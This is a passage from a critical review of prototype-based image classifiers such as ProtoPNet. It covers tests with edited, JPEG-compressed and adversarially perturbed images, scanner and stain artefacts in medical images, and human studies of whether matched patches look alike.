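The classes in such a test must differ in only one property. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) describes an experiment with simple three-dimensional shapes in which two distinct shapes identified each class. ProtoPNet learned the same shape twice, since one was enough to classify the image correctly. If the artificial birds differed in both hue and texture, a low score for texture might be accurate, because the network could have told them apart by hue alone.

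Tests on artificial birds also show that a named property, such as hue, does not fully explain a match. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset of computer-generated birds with known body parts, only 510 of 1,000 patches selected by a ProtoPNet touched the same part as the prototype they matched. About a quarter touched no part of the bird. A high hue score for one of these mismatched patches could be accurate and still mislead a user into thinking the network had compared the colours of two wings.

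Nauta and colleagues had no correct answers to check the global scores against, so they tested whether the scores stay the same on new images. They computed the scores once from the training images and once from the test images, then compared the two sets with a Welch t-test. They report no significant difference for any property, with p-values below 3.5⁻¹¹ (probably a misprint for 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹).

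This reverses the usual reading. A p-value in this test is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal, so a tiny value is evidence that the means differ. Taken literally, the reported numbers contradict the conclusion drawn from them. There could be a misprint, or the test used could be different from the one named, but it is impossible to tell without the underlying scores.

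With 2,000 prototypes in each set, a t-test can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. Some difference would be expected anyway, because each prototype comes from a training image and the network has adapted to those images. The size of the difference would be more informative than the p-value.

Even a correctly reported t-test would not show that the global scores carry over to new images, because it compares averages over all prototypes, whereas a user needs the explanation of each prototype to be stable. If one prototype's hue score changes from 0.2 on the training images to 0.8 on the test images, and another's changes from 0.8 to 0.2, the averages are identical but both explanations are unreliable. Pairing each prototype's training and test scores and computing the correlation across prototypes would test this stability. The claim may well be true, but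 the paper doesn't establish it.

Nauta and colleagues also say that their explanations improve simulatability, but they did not test this with users. Their reason for not asking people about importance doesn't apply here, since simulatability is about what people can predict. A suitable experiment would show one group the prototypes alone and another group the prototypes with their importance scores, then ask both to guess how the network will score new patches. Knowing that "hue matters, shape doesn't" would plausibly help with the webbed foot, but it is less clear whether people can use five numbers for each of several prototypes.

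### Kidney stones

A group that classifies kidney stones has made the most sustained use of the method. Specialists identify a stone's type partly by the colour and texture of its surface, so scores for these properties are close to the terms they already think in. In *Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier by Detection of Prototypical Parts*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of six stone types. Several prototypes showed the same training patch, and the group proposed using importance scores to tell similar-looking prototypes apart. This can work when their vectors differ, but if projection has replaced two prototypes with the same patch vector, their similarity scores are always equal, and so are their importance scores.

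A year later, in *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the bird study's analysis with three backbones and added a brightness edit. ProtoPNets averaged 85.0% accuracy on the original images and 56.9% on the edited ones, while ordinary networks with the same backbones fell from 84.8% to 54.0%. The hue edit lowered accuracy the most on average, and moderate changes in brightness and saturation had little effect.

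They sensibly conclude that researchers should be careful with edits they assume to be small. Their edits followed the specifications of the bird study, which had matched the strengths for one network and one dataset. A 36-degree hue shift may leave a bird recognisable but give one type of stone the colour of another. Anyone who applies the method to new images should therefore match the strengths again. Otherwise a high hue score may only mean that the hue edit was stronger than the others.

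In *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2024) use the scores for a new purpose, to warn of errors. They compare the local scores of a match with the global scores of its prototype. If a prototype usually depends on hue but a particular match depends on something else, the network may have matched the wrong kind of stone. In one example, the network mistook a uric acid stone for struvite. The local and global scores disagreed, and none was above 40% on their scale. In two correctly classified examples, the local and global scores followed the same pattern, and the highest were above 50%.

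Three selected examples can't show how well the warning works. Measuring that would require counting how often local and global scores disagree among the errors and among the correct answers. Nauta and colleagues' bird prototypes also give a reason to doubt the warning, because a match could be good even when it depended on a different property from the prototype's usual one. The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper also searches all 49 positions again after each edit instead of keeping the position fixed. Its local scores may therefore be lower than Nauta and colleagues would have obtained, particularly on stones, where similar texture covers much of the surface and a substitute patch is easy to find.

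### Tests on other prototype networks

Nauta and colleagues expect their method to work with any network that compares images with prototypes, but they tested it only on ProtoPNet. Other researchers have used similar image edits with other designs, usually for a different purpose.

*ProtoPShare* (2020), which introduces a network in which species share prototypes, reports accuracy under changes of hue, saturation, contrast, brightness and perspective. With strong edits, its network of 600 prototypes did slightly better than a ProtoPNet with 1,600. According to Nauta and Seifert, the accuracy of both decreased only slightly even with large edits. Accuracy here measures robustness and is little guide to what the prototypes respond to. If an edit lowers the scores of all species by a similar amount, the predicted species stays the same, even though every prototype's similarity to the image may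 have fallen a lot.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, measured the similarity scores of ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, on birds, cars and two collections of animal photographs. For each image, they recorded how the five highest prototype scores, their locations and the final prediction changed when the image was altered. PIP-Net was the most stable, which they had expected because its training rewards the network for giving two altered versions of an image the same prototypes.

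However, each edited image combined 12.5% more brightness, contrast and saturation with a small shift in hue, added noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. This mixture resembles the differences between two cameras and is a reasonable way to compare the stability of networks, but it can't show which property changed the score. Because the vectors from ProtoPNet's backbone lie close together, Schlinge and colleagues suspect that the backbone encodes mostly general shape and colour. Editing shape and colour separately would test this.

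There is even less evidence for transformers, a network design in which every patch exchanges information with the others. Several recent prototype networks use a transformer as their backbone, but no published study appears to have computed importance scores for the prototypes of such a network. Schlinge and colleagues left transformers for later work.

The closest test is in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), which covers the region a prototype matched and looks for the next-best match. If a prototype matched a red belly, for instance, its next-best match might be a red back. The prototype may be responding to colour more than to the body part, but the back could also share the belly's texture. Covering a region removes all its properties at once, so separating the two explanations would require editing the hue.

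Work on transformers without prototypes suggests that how much a prototype depends on colour may vary with the network's design. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes an experiment that recoloured objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from the vectors at successive stages of a network. In ViT, a widely used transformer for classification, the false colours remained visible at every stage. In DETR, which detects objects, they faded and had almost vanished by the later stages. A prototype that compared DETR's late vectors could therefore hardly depend on hue. One that compared ViT's vectors could, although the presence of colour information doesn't prove that a similarity score uses it.

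Despite these studies, importance scores have not become a standard part of prototype explanations. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and still list it as an open problem that a match doesn't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. They mention *LucidPPN* (2024), which separates colour from the other properties inside the network, but note that it leaves shape and texture unexplained.

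## Tests with compression artefacts and barely visible noise

If people know that a prototype responds to texture, they can compare the texture of the two patches, but they can't make such a comparison when the score depends on something they hardly notice. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that ProtoPNet's scores can depend on such properties. In one experiment, they used the traces that JPEG compression leaves in a photograph to test whether patches that look alike to people still get high scores. In another, they added noise designed to mislead the network and tested whether patches with high scores look alike to people.

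### The JPEG experiment

JPEG shrinks an image file by splitting the picture into small blocks and storing the fine detail of each block approximately. A quality setting, normally between 1 and 100, controls how much detail is kept. Low settings produce artefacts, such as faint edges between blocks and ripples around outlines.

Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random, compressed all images of those species at quality 20, and left the other images unchanged. Something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines photographs from several sources. The team then trained ProtoPNets on the mixture with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19), and otherwise followed Chen and colleagues' procedure.

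They gave the network a compressed version of a test photograph of one of the compressed species. If the network classified it correctly, they noted which prototype had the highest score, then recorded that prototype's score on the clean version of the same photograph. The bird, its pose and the background stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the compression. This difference is much like an importance score for compression, which Nauta and colleagues' five edits don't cover, except that the position where the prototype matches best may change between the two versions.

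In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the compressed photographs match their prototypes in ways that make sense to a person, but the scores drop sharply when the network receives the clean versions. For three of the photographs, one per backbone, the researchers also plotted the 75 highest scores. The order of the prototypes changed between versions, and several of the strongest for one version were no longer among the strongest for the other. If every score had dropped in proportion, the same prototypes would have stayed at the top and the explanation would have looked the same.

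The effect on accuracy was large. The table adds the accuracy of ProtoPNets that the same team trained on ordinary CUB images.

| Backbone | Ordinary training, clean test images | Half-compressed training, test images compressed the same way | Half-compressed training, clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

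With the artefacts in place, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets, even though half of their images had lost detail. This is probably because a network that can detect compression only has to distinguish 100 species instead of 200.

The fall in the last column comes entirely from the half of the species whose training images were compressed. The other 100 species have identical images in both test sets, so their results can't change. For ResNet-18, an overall fall of 35 points therefore means a fall of about 71 points on the compressed half. If both halves started at around 80% accuracy, the network recognised only about 9% of the clean photographs of the species in that half. The same calculation gives about 10% for ResNet-34 and 18% for VGG-19.

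ProtoPNet's training objective helps explain why the networks relied so heavily on compression. Artefacts cover the whole picture, so every patch vector can encode them, which helps separate each species from 100 others at once, whereas a wing stripe is visible in only a few patches and may distinguish only a few species.

### What a user would have seen

A user of one of these networks would have seen the usual high-scoring pairs of crops, such as the head of a test bird next to the head of a training bird. If a species' training photographs were compressed, projection takes its prototype from one of them, so the prototype's picture contains the artefacts. But a viewer sees a head, and nothing in the explanation points to the compression.

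The scores and weights in the explanation would still be the ones that produced the label, so checking them wouldn't help.

Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem either. A developer who held out part of the half-compressed collection for testing would measure an accuracy of 80% or more and see plausible matches. The failure appears only with clean photographs of the compressed species, which the developer might not have.

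### Moving a match with crafted noise

For the noise experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose a correctly classified photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, for example a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match somewhere else. Their search method, projected gradient descent, uses the network's own calculations to work out which pixel changes have the most effect. Over 40 steps it tries to maximise

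mean score at the new position − mean score at the original position.

The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%, and it covered only the patches involved.

In one example, the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the head. The network still named the species correctly, because ProtoPNet ignores where a match occurs and the species' total score barely changes as long as some patch scores high. The network can therefore give the right label even when its explanation is absurd.

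To see how often this works, the researchers tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 random test photographs that the network had classified correctly. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. However, they counted a photograph as a success if they could move just one of the five matches to any other patch, even a neighbouring one that might still show part of the head. The rates therefore show that matches are easy to move, but not that a match can be moved from the head to the stomach in nearly every photograph.

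Noise can change the predicted label as easily as the match. When the researchers aimed noise of the same strength at the label instead, the accuracy of both networks fell to 0.0%. Ordinary image classifiers have the same weakness, and comparing patches with prototypes does not protect a network from it. Hoffmann and colleagues call their noise result "not overly surprising".

### Two remedies

The standard defence against crafted noise is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that contain such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of it on two backbones.

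| Backbone and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with noise aimed at the label | Photographs with a movable match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the success rate by about two thirds, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean photographs by around 20 points. Few users would accept that loss when someone can still manipulate the explanation for about three photographs in ten.

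Compression has a simpler remedy. During training, the researchers gave every image a 50% chance of compression at quality 20, whatever its species, so that artefacts no longer helped to identify the bird. On clean test images, ResNet-18 then reached 76.32% accuracy, 0.6 points above the ordinary ProtoPNet. ResNet-34 reached 77.70%, a loss of 1.9 points, and VGG-19 reached 76.30%, almost no change. The top scores for the same three photographs changed much less between the compressed and clean versions, although some erratic changes remained.

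Hoffmann and colleagues write that both remedies reduce accuracy, and Nauta and Seifert repeat this in their review. This is clearly true for adversarial training. For random compression, the loss is consistent only relative to the 80 to 82% the networks had reached with the help of the artefacts, and that accuracy was of little use on clean photographs.

Random compression requires clean images to start from. If all the photographs of a species are already compressed, compressing them again won't restore the lost detail, and the network will never see a clean example of that species. The developer would have to compress the photographs of the other species to match. The developer also has to suspect that compression is a problem, and nothing in the prototypes suggests it.

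### Objections to the experiments

One objection to the JPEG experiment is that any classifier would probably have learned to use the compression artefact, because the researchers planted it as a clue to the species. They didn't train an ordinary network on the same images, so we can't tell whether prototypes made the problem better or worse. But their criticism is mainly that the prototypes didn't reveal the network's reliance on compression, and the experiment would have been a success for prototype networks if they had.

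The planted clue limits what we can conclude from the result. In the JPEG experiment, the networks had learned to rely on compression artefacts, and the scores fell when the artefacts were missing. Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how a ProtoPNet with ordinary training responds to a compressed photograph. Nauta and Seifert nevertheless summarise the result as ProtoPNet giving drastically lower scores to images after slight changes such as compression.

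In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how closely JPEG settings are linked to image class in ImageNet, the collection on which Chen and colleagues' backbones were first trained. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. In the half-compressed bird images it would be 1, because the species determines the compression.

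Stojnić and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of ImageNet with planted links of increasing strength between JPEG settings and image classes. The stronger the link, the more the networks relied on compression to judge what an image showed. With no link, the network's vectors contained almost no usable information about JPEG settings. They contained more after training on the original ImageNet, so its weak natural link does have an effect. In the network trained on the original images, this information faded in the later layers, which supply ProtoPNet's patch vectors, whereas with a strong planted link it kept growing. The JPEG experiment is thus an extreme case of something that happens mildly in ordinary training. The risk is probably highest in small collections with few sources, where most examples of one class may come from a single camera or hospital.

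Another weakness is that Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate the falling scores with images on which the experiment worked, and report no average fall over the whole test set. The accuracy figures partly make up for this, because they cover every test image and the label depends only on the similarity scores. The scores must have shifted enough to change the winning species for most clean photographs of the compressed species. We still can't tell how far the top prototype's score usually fell, because the scores of other species' prototypes may also have risen.

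Hoffmann and colleagues describe the artefacts as barely perceptible, but no one asked viewers whether they could see them. Quality 20 is fairly strong compression, and a careful viewer might notice blocks in a smooth stretch of sky. The main argument doesn't depend on whether the artefacts are visible, because their condition requires only that the two versions look similar, and a person who notices the blocks still sees the same head. Visibility matters more for whether a user could discover the problem from the prototype's picture. A simple test would be to show people prototypes from species with compressed images and species with clean ones, and ask them to sort the two kinds.

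The crafted noise is unlikely to occur by chance. Someone has to compute it for a particular network and photograph, and would need a motive for spoiling the explanation while leaving the label correct. The noise experiment is useful mainly because it shows that patches can be close in latent space without looking at all alike. The JPEG experiment is more relevant to everyday use, because compression happens without an attacker.

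### Cameras, scanners and hospitals

Cameras and scanners also leave traces in images that can affect similarity. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that can serve as backbones. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each network had to find its partner by similarity. This was harder when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph. Some networks that were almost always right when those photographs came from the other type fell below 85%, because they ranked a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera above the partner photograph.

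Ramos and colleagues also varied JPEG quality. When all the stored images had one quality setting and the test image had another, the networks classified the test image nearly as well as before. Accuracy changed much more when compression coincided with the class, as it did with the half-compressed birds. CLIP and similar networks trained on images with captions were the most sensitive, and self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 were the least. All these comparisons used whole images, so they show how a backbone's vectors behave but not how an individual prototype does.

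Tissue images are a clear natural case, because laboratories stain and scan samples differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten networks on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest others in latent space and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Chance would give a ratio of about 1 in this collection. Nine of the ten networks scored below 1, so their nearest patches shared a centre more often than a cancer type. The best network reached 1.2. A prototype network built on one of the other nine could easily pair two patches because the same laboratory had stained them. *HERO* (2026), which introduces another network for tissue images, warns that any model built on vectors from such networks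 inherits their information about centre, scanner and stain.

Kuritcyn, Kletzander and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology*, came closest to repeating the before-and-after comparison with real equipment. They digitised the same slices of colon tissue with five scanners and one manually operated microscope. Their classifier assigns a patch to the tissue type with the nearest prototype, though each prototype is an average of many patches and doesn't correspond to a single image. When trained on images from one scanner, the classifier was on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the other five versions of the slices. Ordinary classifiers lost 41 points, so prototypes may have helped. Randomly changing colour and sharpness during training brought accuracy on the other scanners back to around 90%, but images from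 the manual microscope remained harder to classify.

All the training images in that study came from one scanner, so the scanner couldn't serve as a clue to the tissue type. Unfamiliar equipment alone disturbed the distances. Hospitals can face both problems at once if a new scanner arrives after a network has learned to associate the old one with a disease.

People can use prototypes to find a misleading clue if the clue is visible. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained a prototype network to detect hip fractures in X-rays. Looking at the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 linked to fractures responded only to one type of view, taken in the hospital's emergency room when a patient can't move. In a collection of skin photographs, many harmless lesions had coloured calibration stickers next to them,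 and 43 prototypes responded to the stickers. Pasting stickers into photographs of malignant lesions reduced the network's accuracy on those photographs from 67% to 9%. After the researchers switched off the sticker prototypes, accuracy recovered to 66%.

Neither step of this repair would be easy with compression. A person looking at the prototypes would have no sticker to notice, and switching off single prototypes may fail if many of them encode the artefact. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) found, in *This looks more like that*, that most prototypes in a ProtoPNet can encode it.

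It isn't known how often medical prototype networks match images by scanner or laboratory. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 101 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 of them explain their results with image parts or earlier cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

Developers can reduce the influence of such traces without knowing which ones are present. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning some grey during training made a network much less sensitive to both processing and camera settings. For birds or stained tissue, however, this also makes the network less sensitive to colour, which people use when they compare patches, so it could narrow the similarity gap for compression and widen it for hue. Matched images avoid some of this conflict because training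 on them helps the network separate out differences that come from the equipment. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends them for tissue networks that have already finished their main training.

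## Asking people whether the matched patches look alike

The experiments with edited, compressed and noisy images rely on the researchers' own view of which patches look alike. Few readers would say that a bird's head looks like its stomach, but most matches are less clear-cut. Several teams have therefore asked other people to judge whether matched patches look alike.

### Ratings on a four-point scale

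The best-known study of this kind is *HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested networks for shape and texture. HIVE is a set of tasks for testing visual explanations on people, and the study applied it to two heatmap methods and two prototype networks. One of the networks was a ProtoPNet that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on CUB. Kim, Meister and colleagues removed 331 of its 2,000 prototypes to make it easier to interpret, which left it with an accuracy of 79.9%. The other was ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, it compares the photograph with one prototype and chooses a branch based on whether the similarity score is high enough, until it reaches a species.

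The researchers recruited 50 participants for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated pairs of patches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers removed the similarity scores from the explanations and, for ProtoPNet, shuffled the order of the matches, so that neither the scores nor the order could influence the ratings.

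For ProtoPNet, participants gave these ratings during two tasks. In the agreement task, they saw ten photographs, five that the network had classified correctly and five that it had classified wrongly. Each came with the explanation for the predicted species, and participants rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four species and chose the one they thought correct.

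The Pearson correlation between ProtoTree's scores and the human ratings was 0.06. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The scores account for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings.

ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable from one photograph to the next, so Kim and colleagues ranked the prototypes and used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task.

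Here, a negative correlation means that people tended to give higher ratings to the matches the network scored higher. The comparison apparently uses the network's ranks, where 1 is the highest score, and people's ratings, where 4 is the most similar. With perfect agreement, the match ranked 1 would have the highest average rating and the last-ranked match the lowest, giving a correlation of −1. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative correlation and reported no significant one (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12).

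Both results therefore lean towards agreement, and whether they count as significant depends on the number of data points. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives that number, but the p-values reveal it. The usual test converts a correlation ρ from n points into

t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)).

With n = 10, the two correlations give t = −0.73 and t = −1.72, and p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, which match the published values. ProtoPNet starts with ten prototypes per species, so each of the ten points is probably the average rating for one rank.

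With only ten points, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.63 to be significant at the common threshold of 0.05, and about 0.87 at the threshold of 0.001 that Kim and colleagues chose. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of −0.52 runs from −0.87 to 0.16, or from strong agreement to slight disagreement. The ProtoPNet result is therefore weak evidence that scores and ratings are unrelated, and papers that cite it as proof of a gap rely on the wrong number.

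The individual ratings could probably settle the question. If each explanation showed all the remaining prototypes of a species, about eight on average, participants gave about 4,000 ratings in the agreement task and 6,700 in the distinction task. Analyzing these would be far more precise than analyzing averages. It would also be closer to what a user needs to know, because averages can follow the ranks perfectly even when people reject many of the individual matches.

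Another result from the same study suggests that people and ProtoPNet agree to some extent. In the distinction task, participants chose the correct species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had classified all of these photographs correctly, so the correct species was also the one to which it gave the highest total. Participants rated the prototypes of the species they chose 2.9 on average and the others 2.1, so they seem to have chosen by likeness. However, the explanations included the photographs that the prototypes came from, so participants could have compared whole birds and paid little attention to the patches. With ProtoTree, participants chose correctly only 33.8% of the time.

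### Confidence in wrong predictions

In the agreement task, participants judged 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions to be correct. Kim and colleagues see this as part of a confirmation bias, in which people tend to believe a prediction because it comes with an explanation. On the same bird dataset, participants accepted more of the wrong predictions when shown either of the two heatmap methods. They accepted 67.2% with GradCAM, which highlights the regions that mattered to an already trained network, and 57.6% with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions.

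For ProtoPNet alone, the evidence for a bias is weak. Someone guessing at random would accept 50% of the wrong predictions. Participants' average confidence in the wrong predictions was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, just below the midpoint. They judged 60% of all the predictions correctly, which implies that they accepted nearly three quarters of the correct ones. They were slightly able to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and were otherwise close to guessing. Nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, so it is also unclear whether the prototypes made people more trusting.

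Anyone who relied on the matches to catch ProtoPNet's mistakes would have missed more than half of them. Participants still valued the explanations. In the agreement study, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 5.8 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 9.4 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They also rated their own understanding of ProtoPNet at 4.0 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.7 after seeing how well they had done.

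### Accepting or rejecting a match

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to much of HIVE's design. It covered only two prototype networks and one dataset. They consider its four-point scale unreliable because people mean different things by "somewhat similar". The tasks used the correct species to judge the explanations, although nothing indicated that participants could tell 200 kinds of bird apart. HIVE also assumes that each prototype makes sense by itself, but some show only background. It draws patches as rectangles, which can cover much more than the area the network responded to. It also hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by species, so participants don't follow the network's steps to a decision.

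The objection to rectangles is the most serious one for the similarity ratings, because a participant may have rated how alike two heads looked when the network had matched the twigs behind them. The objection to the scale matters less, since averaging reduces the noise from people using it differently. Hiding the scores was right for this purpose, because someone who sees a high score next to a pair of patches may rate them as more alike.

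Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks and a baseline method, ACE, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds (CUB), cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives from ImageNet. The networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four variants. TesNet trains the prototypes of a species to point in different directions in latent space, and SPARROW adds training terms meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. In Deformable ProtoPNet the pieces of a prototype can shift position, and in ProtoPool the species share prototypes. ACE cuts images into segments and groups those with similar vectors, but it isn't a classifier. The researchers drew an outline around the area where the response was above 70%, instead of a rectangle.

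Participants saw two matches side by side, each consisting of a prototype and the region it had matched in a test photograph. The two matches came from different methods. For classifiers, the matches used the prototypes that mattered most to the decision. In one version of the experiment, participants picked the match whose prototype and region looked more alike. In the other, which covered 1,984 pairs, they could also answer "both" or "none". The table shows how often they accepted each method's matches in this second version, along with the results of two further experiments. In one, people judged prototypes in isolation, and in the other, they predicted the network's decisions.

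| Method | Matches accepted as similar | Prototypes accepted by themselves | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 42.98% | 95.18% | 92.86% |
| ProtoPNet | 40.41% | 65.50% | 96.01% |
| SPARROW | 36.74% | 51.79% | 85.40% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.03% | 60.26% | 89.92% |
| ProtoTree | 34.97% | 89.56% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 31.71% | 61.11% | 48.77% |
| ACE | 30.56% | 53.25% | not tested |

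Participants rejected more than half of the matches from every method. If the pairs were spread evenly, each method appeared in about 570 of them, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. The difference between TesNet and ProtoPNet is smaller than that, so the order near the top means little.

When participants had to choose one of the two matches, they picked TesNet's 71.88% of the time and ProtoPNet's 64.47%. A method can therefore win most comparisons even if people would reject most of its matches when given the option. Similarly, Moffett and colleagues found that people perceived cosine prototypes as more similar than the alternative, but the cosine matches might still not look alike.

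ACE trains no prototypes. It only groups segments that lie close together in an ordinary classifier's vector space, yet people accepted fewer than a third of its pairs. So at least part of the similarity gap probably comes from the backbone's vectors and would exist without prototype training.

Acceptance rates for prototypes and matches differ most for ProtoTree and TesNet. People accepted 90% of ProtoTree's individual prototypes but only 35% of its matches, and 95% of TesNet's individual prototypes but only 43% of its matches. These rates come from different questions, though. For a single prototype, participants decided whether the outline contained an identifying part of the animal or car and nothing else. A clearly outlined beak passes that test even if the network matches it with a foot.

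In an extreme case that Davoodi and colleagues found while preparing the experiments, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with only seven prototypes, one for each group, even though these bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. They explain that a photograph only has to lie closer to its own group's prototype than to the other six. The nearest prototype can therefore be far away and still give the right label. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter, but it can also make each match less convincing.

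### Weaknesses in the match experiment

The instructions asked participants which regions were "conceptually closer", and gave a cat's face and its paws as an example of regions that are not. A participant who followed them would reject a red belly matched with a red back, even if the two patches looked nearly identical. The figures therefore combine rejections of patches that look different with rejections of patches that show different parts. Tests on computer-generated birds in *FunnyBirds* showed that ProtoPNet often matches different parts.

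Letting participants answer "both" or "none" didn't remove the comparison either, because the instructions still told them to select the match that was closer than the other. They could therefore reject a fair match because a better one was beside it. People accepted TesNet's matches 31% of the time next to SPARROW's and 53% of the time next to ProtoTree's. Each combination had an average of about 94 pairs, so some of that difference will be due to chance.

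People also had to answer all seven practice questions correctly before they could take part. This kept out people who clicked at random, but it also favoured those who shared the researchers' idea of similarity, because the researchers had decided which answers were right.

It is hard to judge how low 40% is without a baseline. People don't fully agree with each other about similarity, and the study didn't test how many matches chosen by people the participants would accept. The figures also pool birds, cars and mammals. The networks weren't all strong, since training stopped once a network reached 70% accuracy on birds and cars or 90% on the animal groups, and ProtoPool stayed below 50% on cars.

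Even with these faults, the study is better evidence of a similarity gap in ProtoPNet than HIVE's ten data points are. People looked at the network's most important matches, with the matched area properly outlined, and rejected three in five.

### Predicting decisions by counting votes

The last column of the table seems to contradict this. Participants could predict 96.01% of ProtoPNet's decisions from its explanations, so they apparently understood the network even though they rejected most of its matches.

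They could do so because the explanation for each photograph showed the ten prototypes with the highest scores, each with a confidence level and the number of its class. The confidence level was 100% for the best match and proportionally lower for the rest. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers and guess which class the network had picked.

Suppose six of the ten prototypes are numbered 17, including the three with the highest confidence, and the other four are numbered 5 or 42. The answer is obviously 17, and a participant could give it without seeing the pictures or judging whether any patches look alike. ProtoPNet decides in much the same way, by adding up weighted scores for each species, so a participant who counts the numbers is imitating the network's last step.

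ProtoPool's result supports this reading. Its prototypes belong to several classes at once, so each came with three class numbers, which made the votes much harder to count. Participants predicted only 48.77% of ProtoPool's decisions, compared with 85.40% of SPARROW's, even though they had accepted ProtoPool's matches only about five percentage points less often. Difficulty in counting explains the gap in predictions better than a lack of likeness between the patches does.

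The selection of photographs also made the task easier. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the network made the same decision with its ten strongest prototypes as with all of them. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met this condition.

HIVE's distinction task hid the scores and weights, so participants had to judge likeness, and they picked the right species out of four 54.5% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, including the backbone, the photographs and the number of possible answers. A better test would give one group the full explanations and another group only the class numbers and confidence levels, without the pictures. If both groups predicted about 96% of the decisions, the pictures would not have helped.

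Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people seem able to understand how most of these networks reach their decisions. That conclusion is fair for how the networks add up similarity scores. But in the test of simulatability, participants predicted the output from similarity scores they were given, rather than from the patches those scores are supposed to describe.

### Ratings from 2026

Recent methods build prototype explanations for networks that are already trained, and their designers often ask people directly about visual similarity. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that label every pixel of a photograph. It transforms the network's vectors so that each number in them responds to one compact region, then shows the training patches that produce the strongest response.

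Twenty-six people with no special background rated how similar a prototype was to elements of the input image. Their average rating was 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The median was 3, labelled "partially similar" on the questionnaire. They gave higher ratings to the coherence of the prototypes in a row (3.56) and to whether the feature was present in the image (3.60). As with TesNet, people rated the prototypes themselves higher than their similarity to the image.

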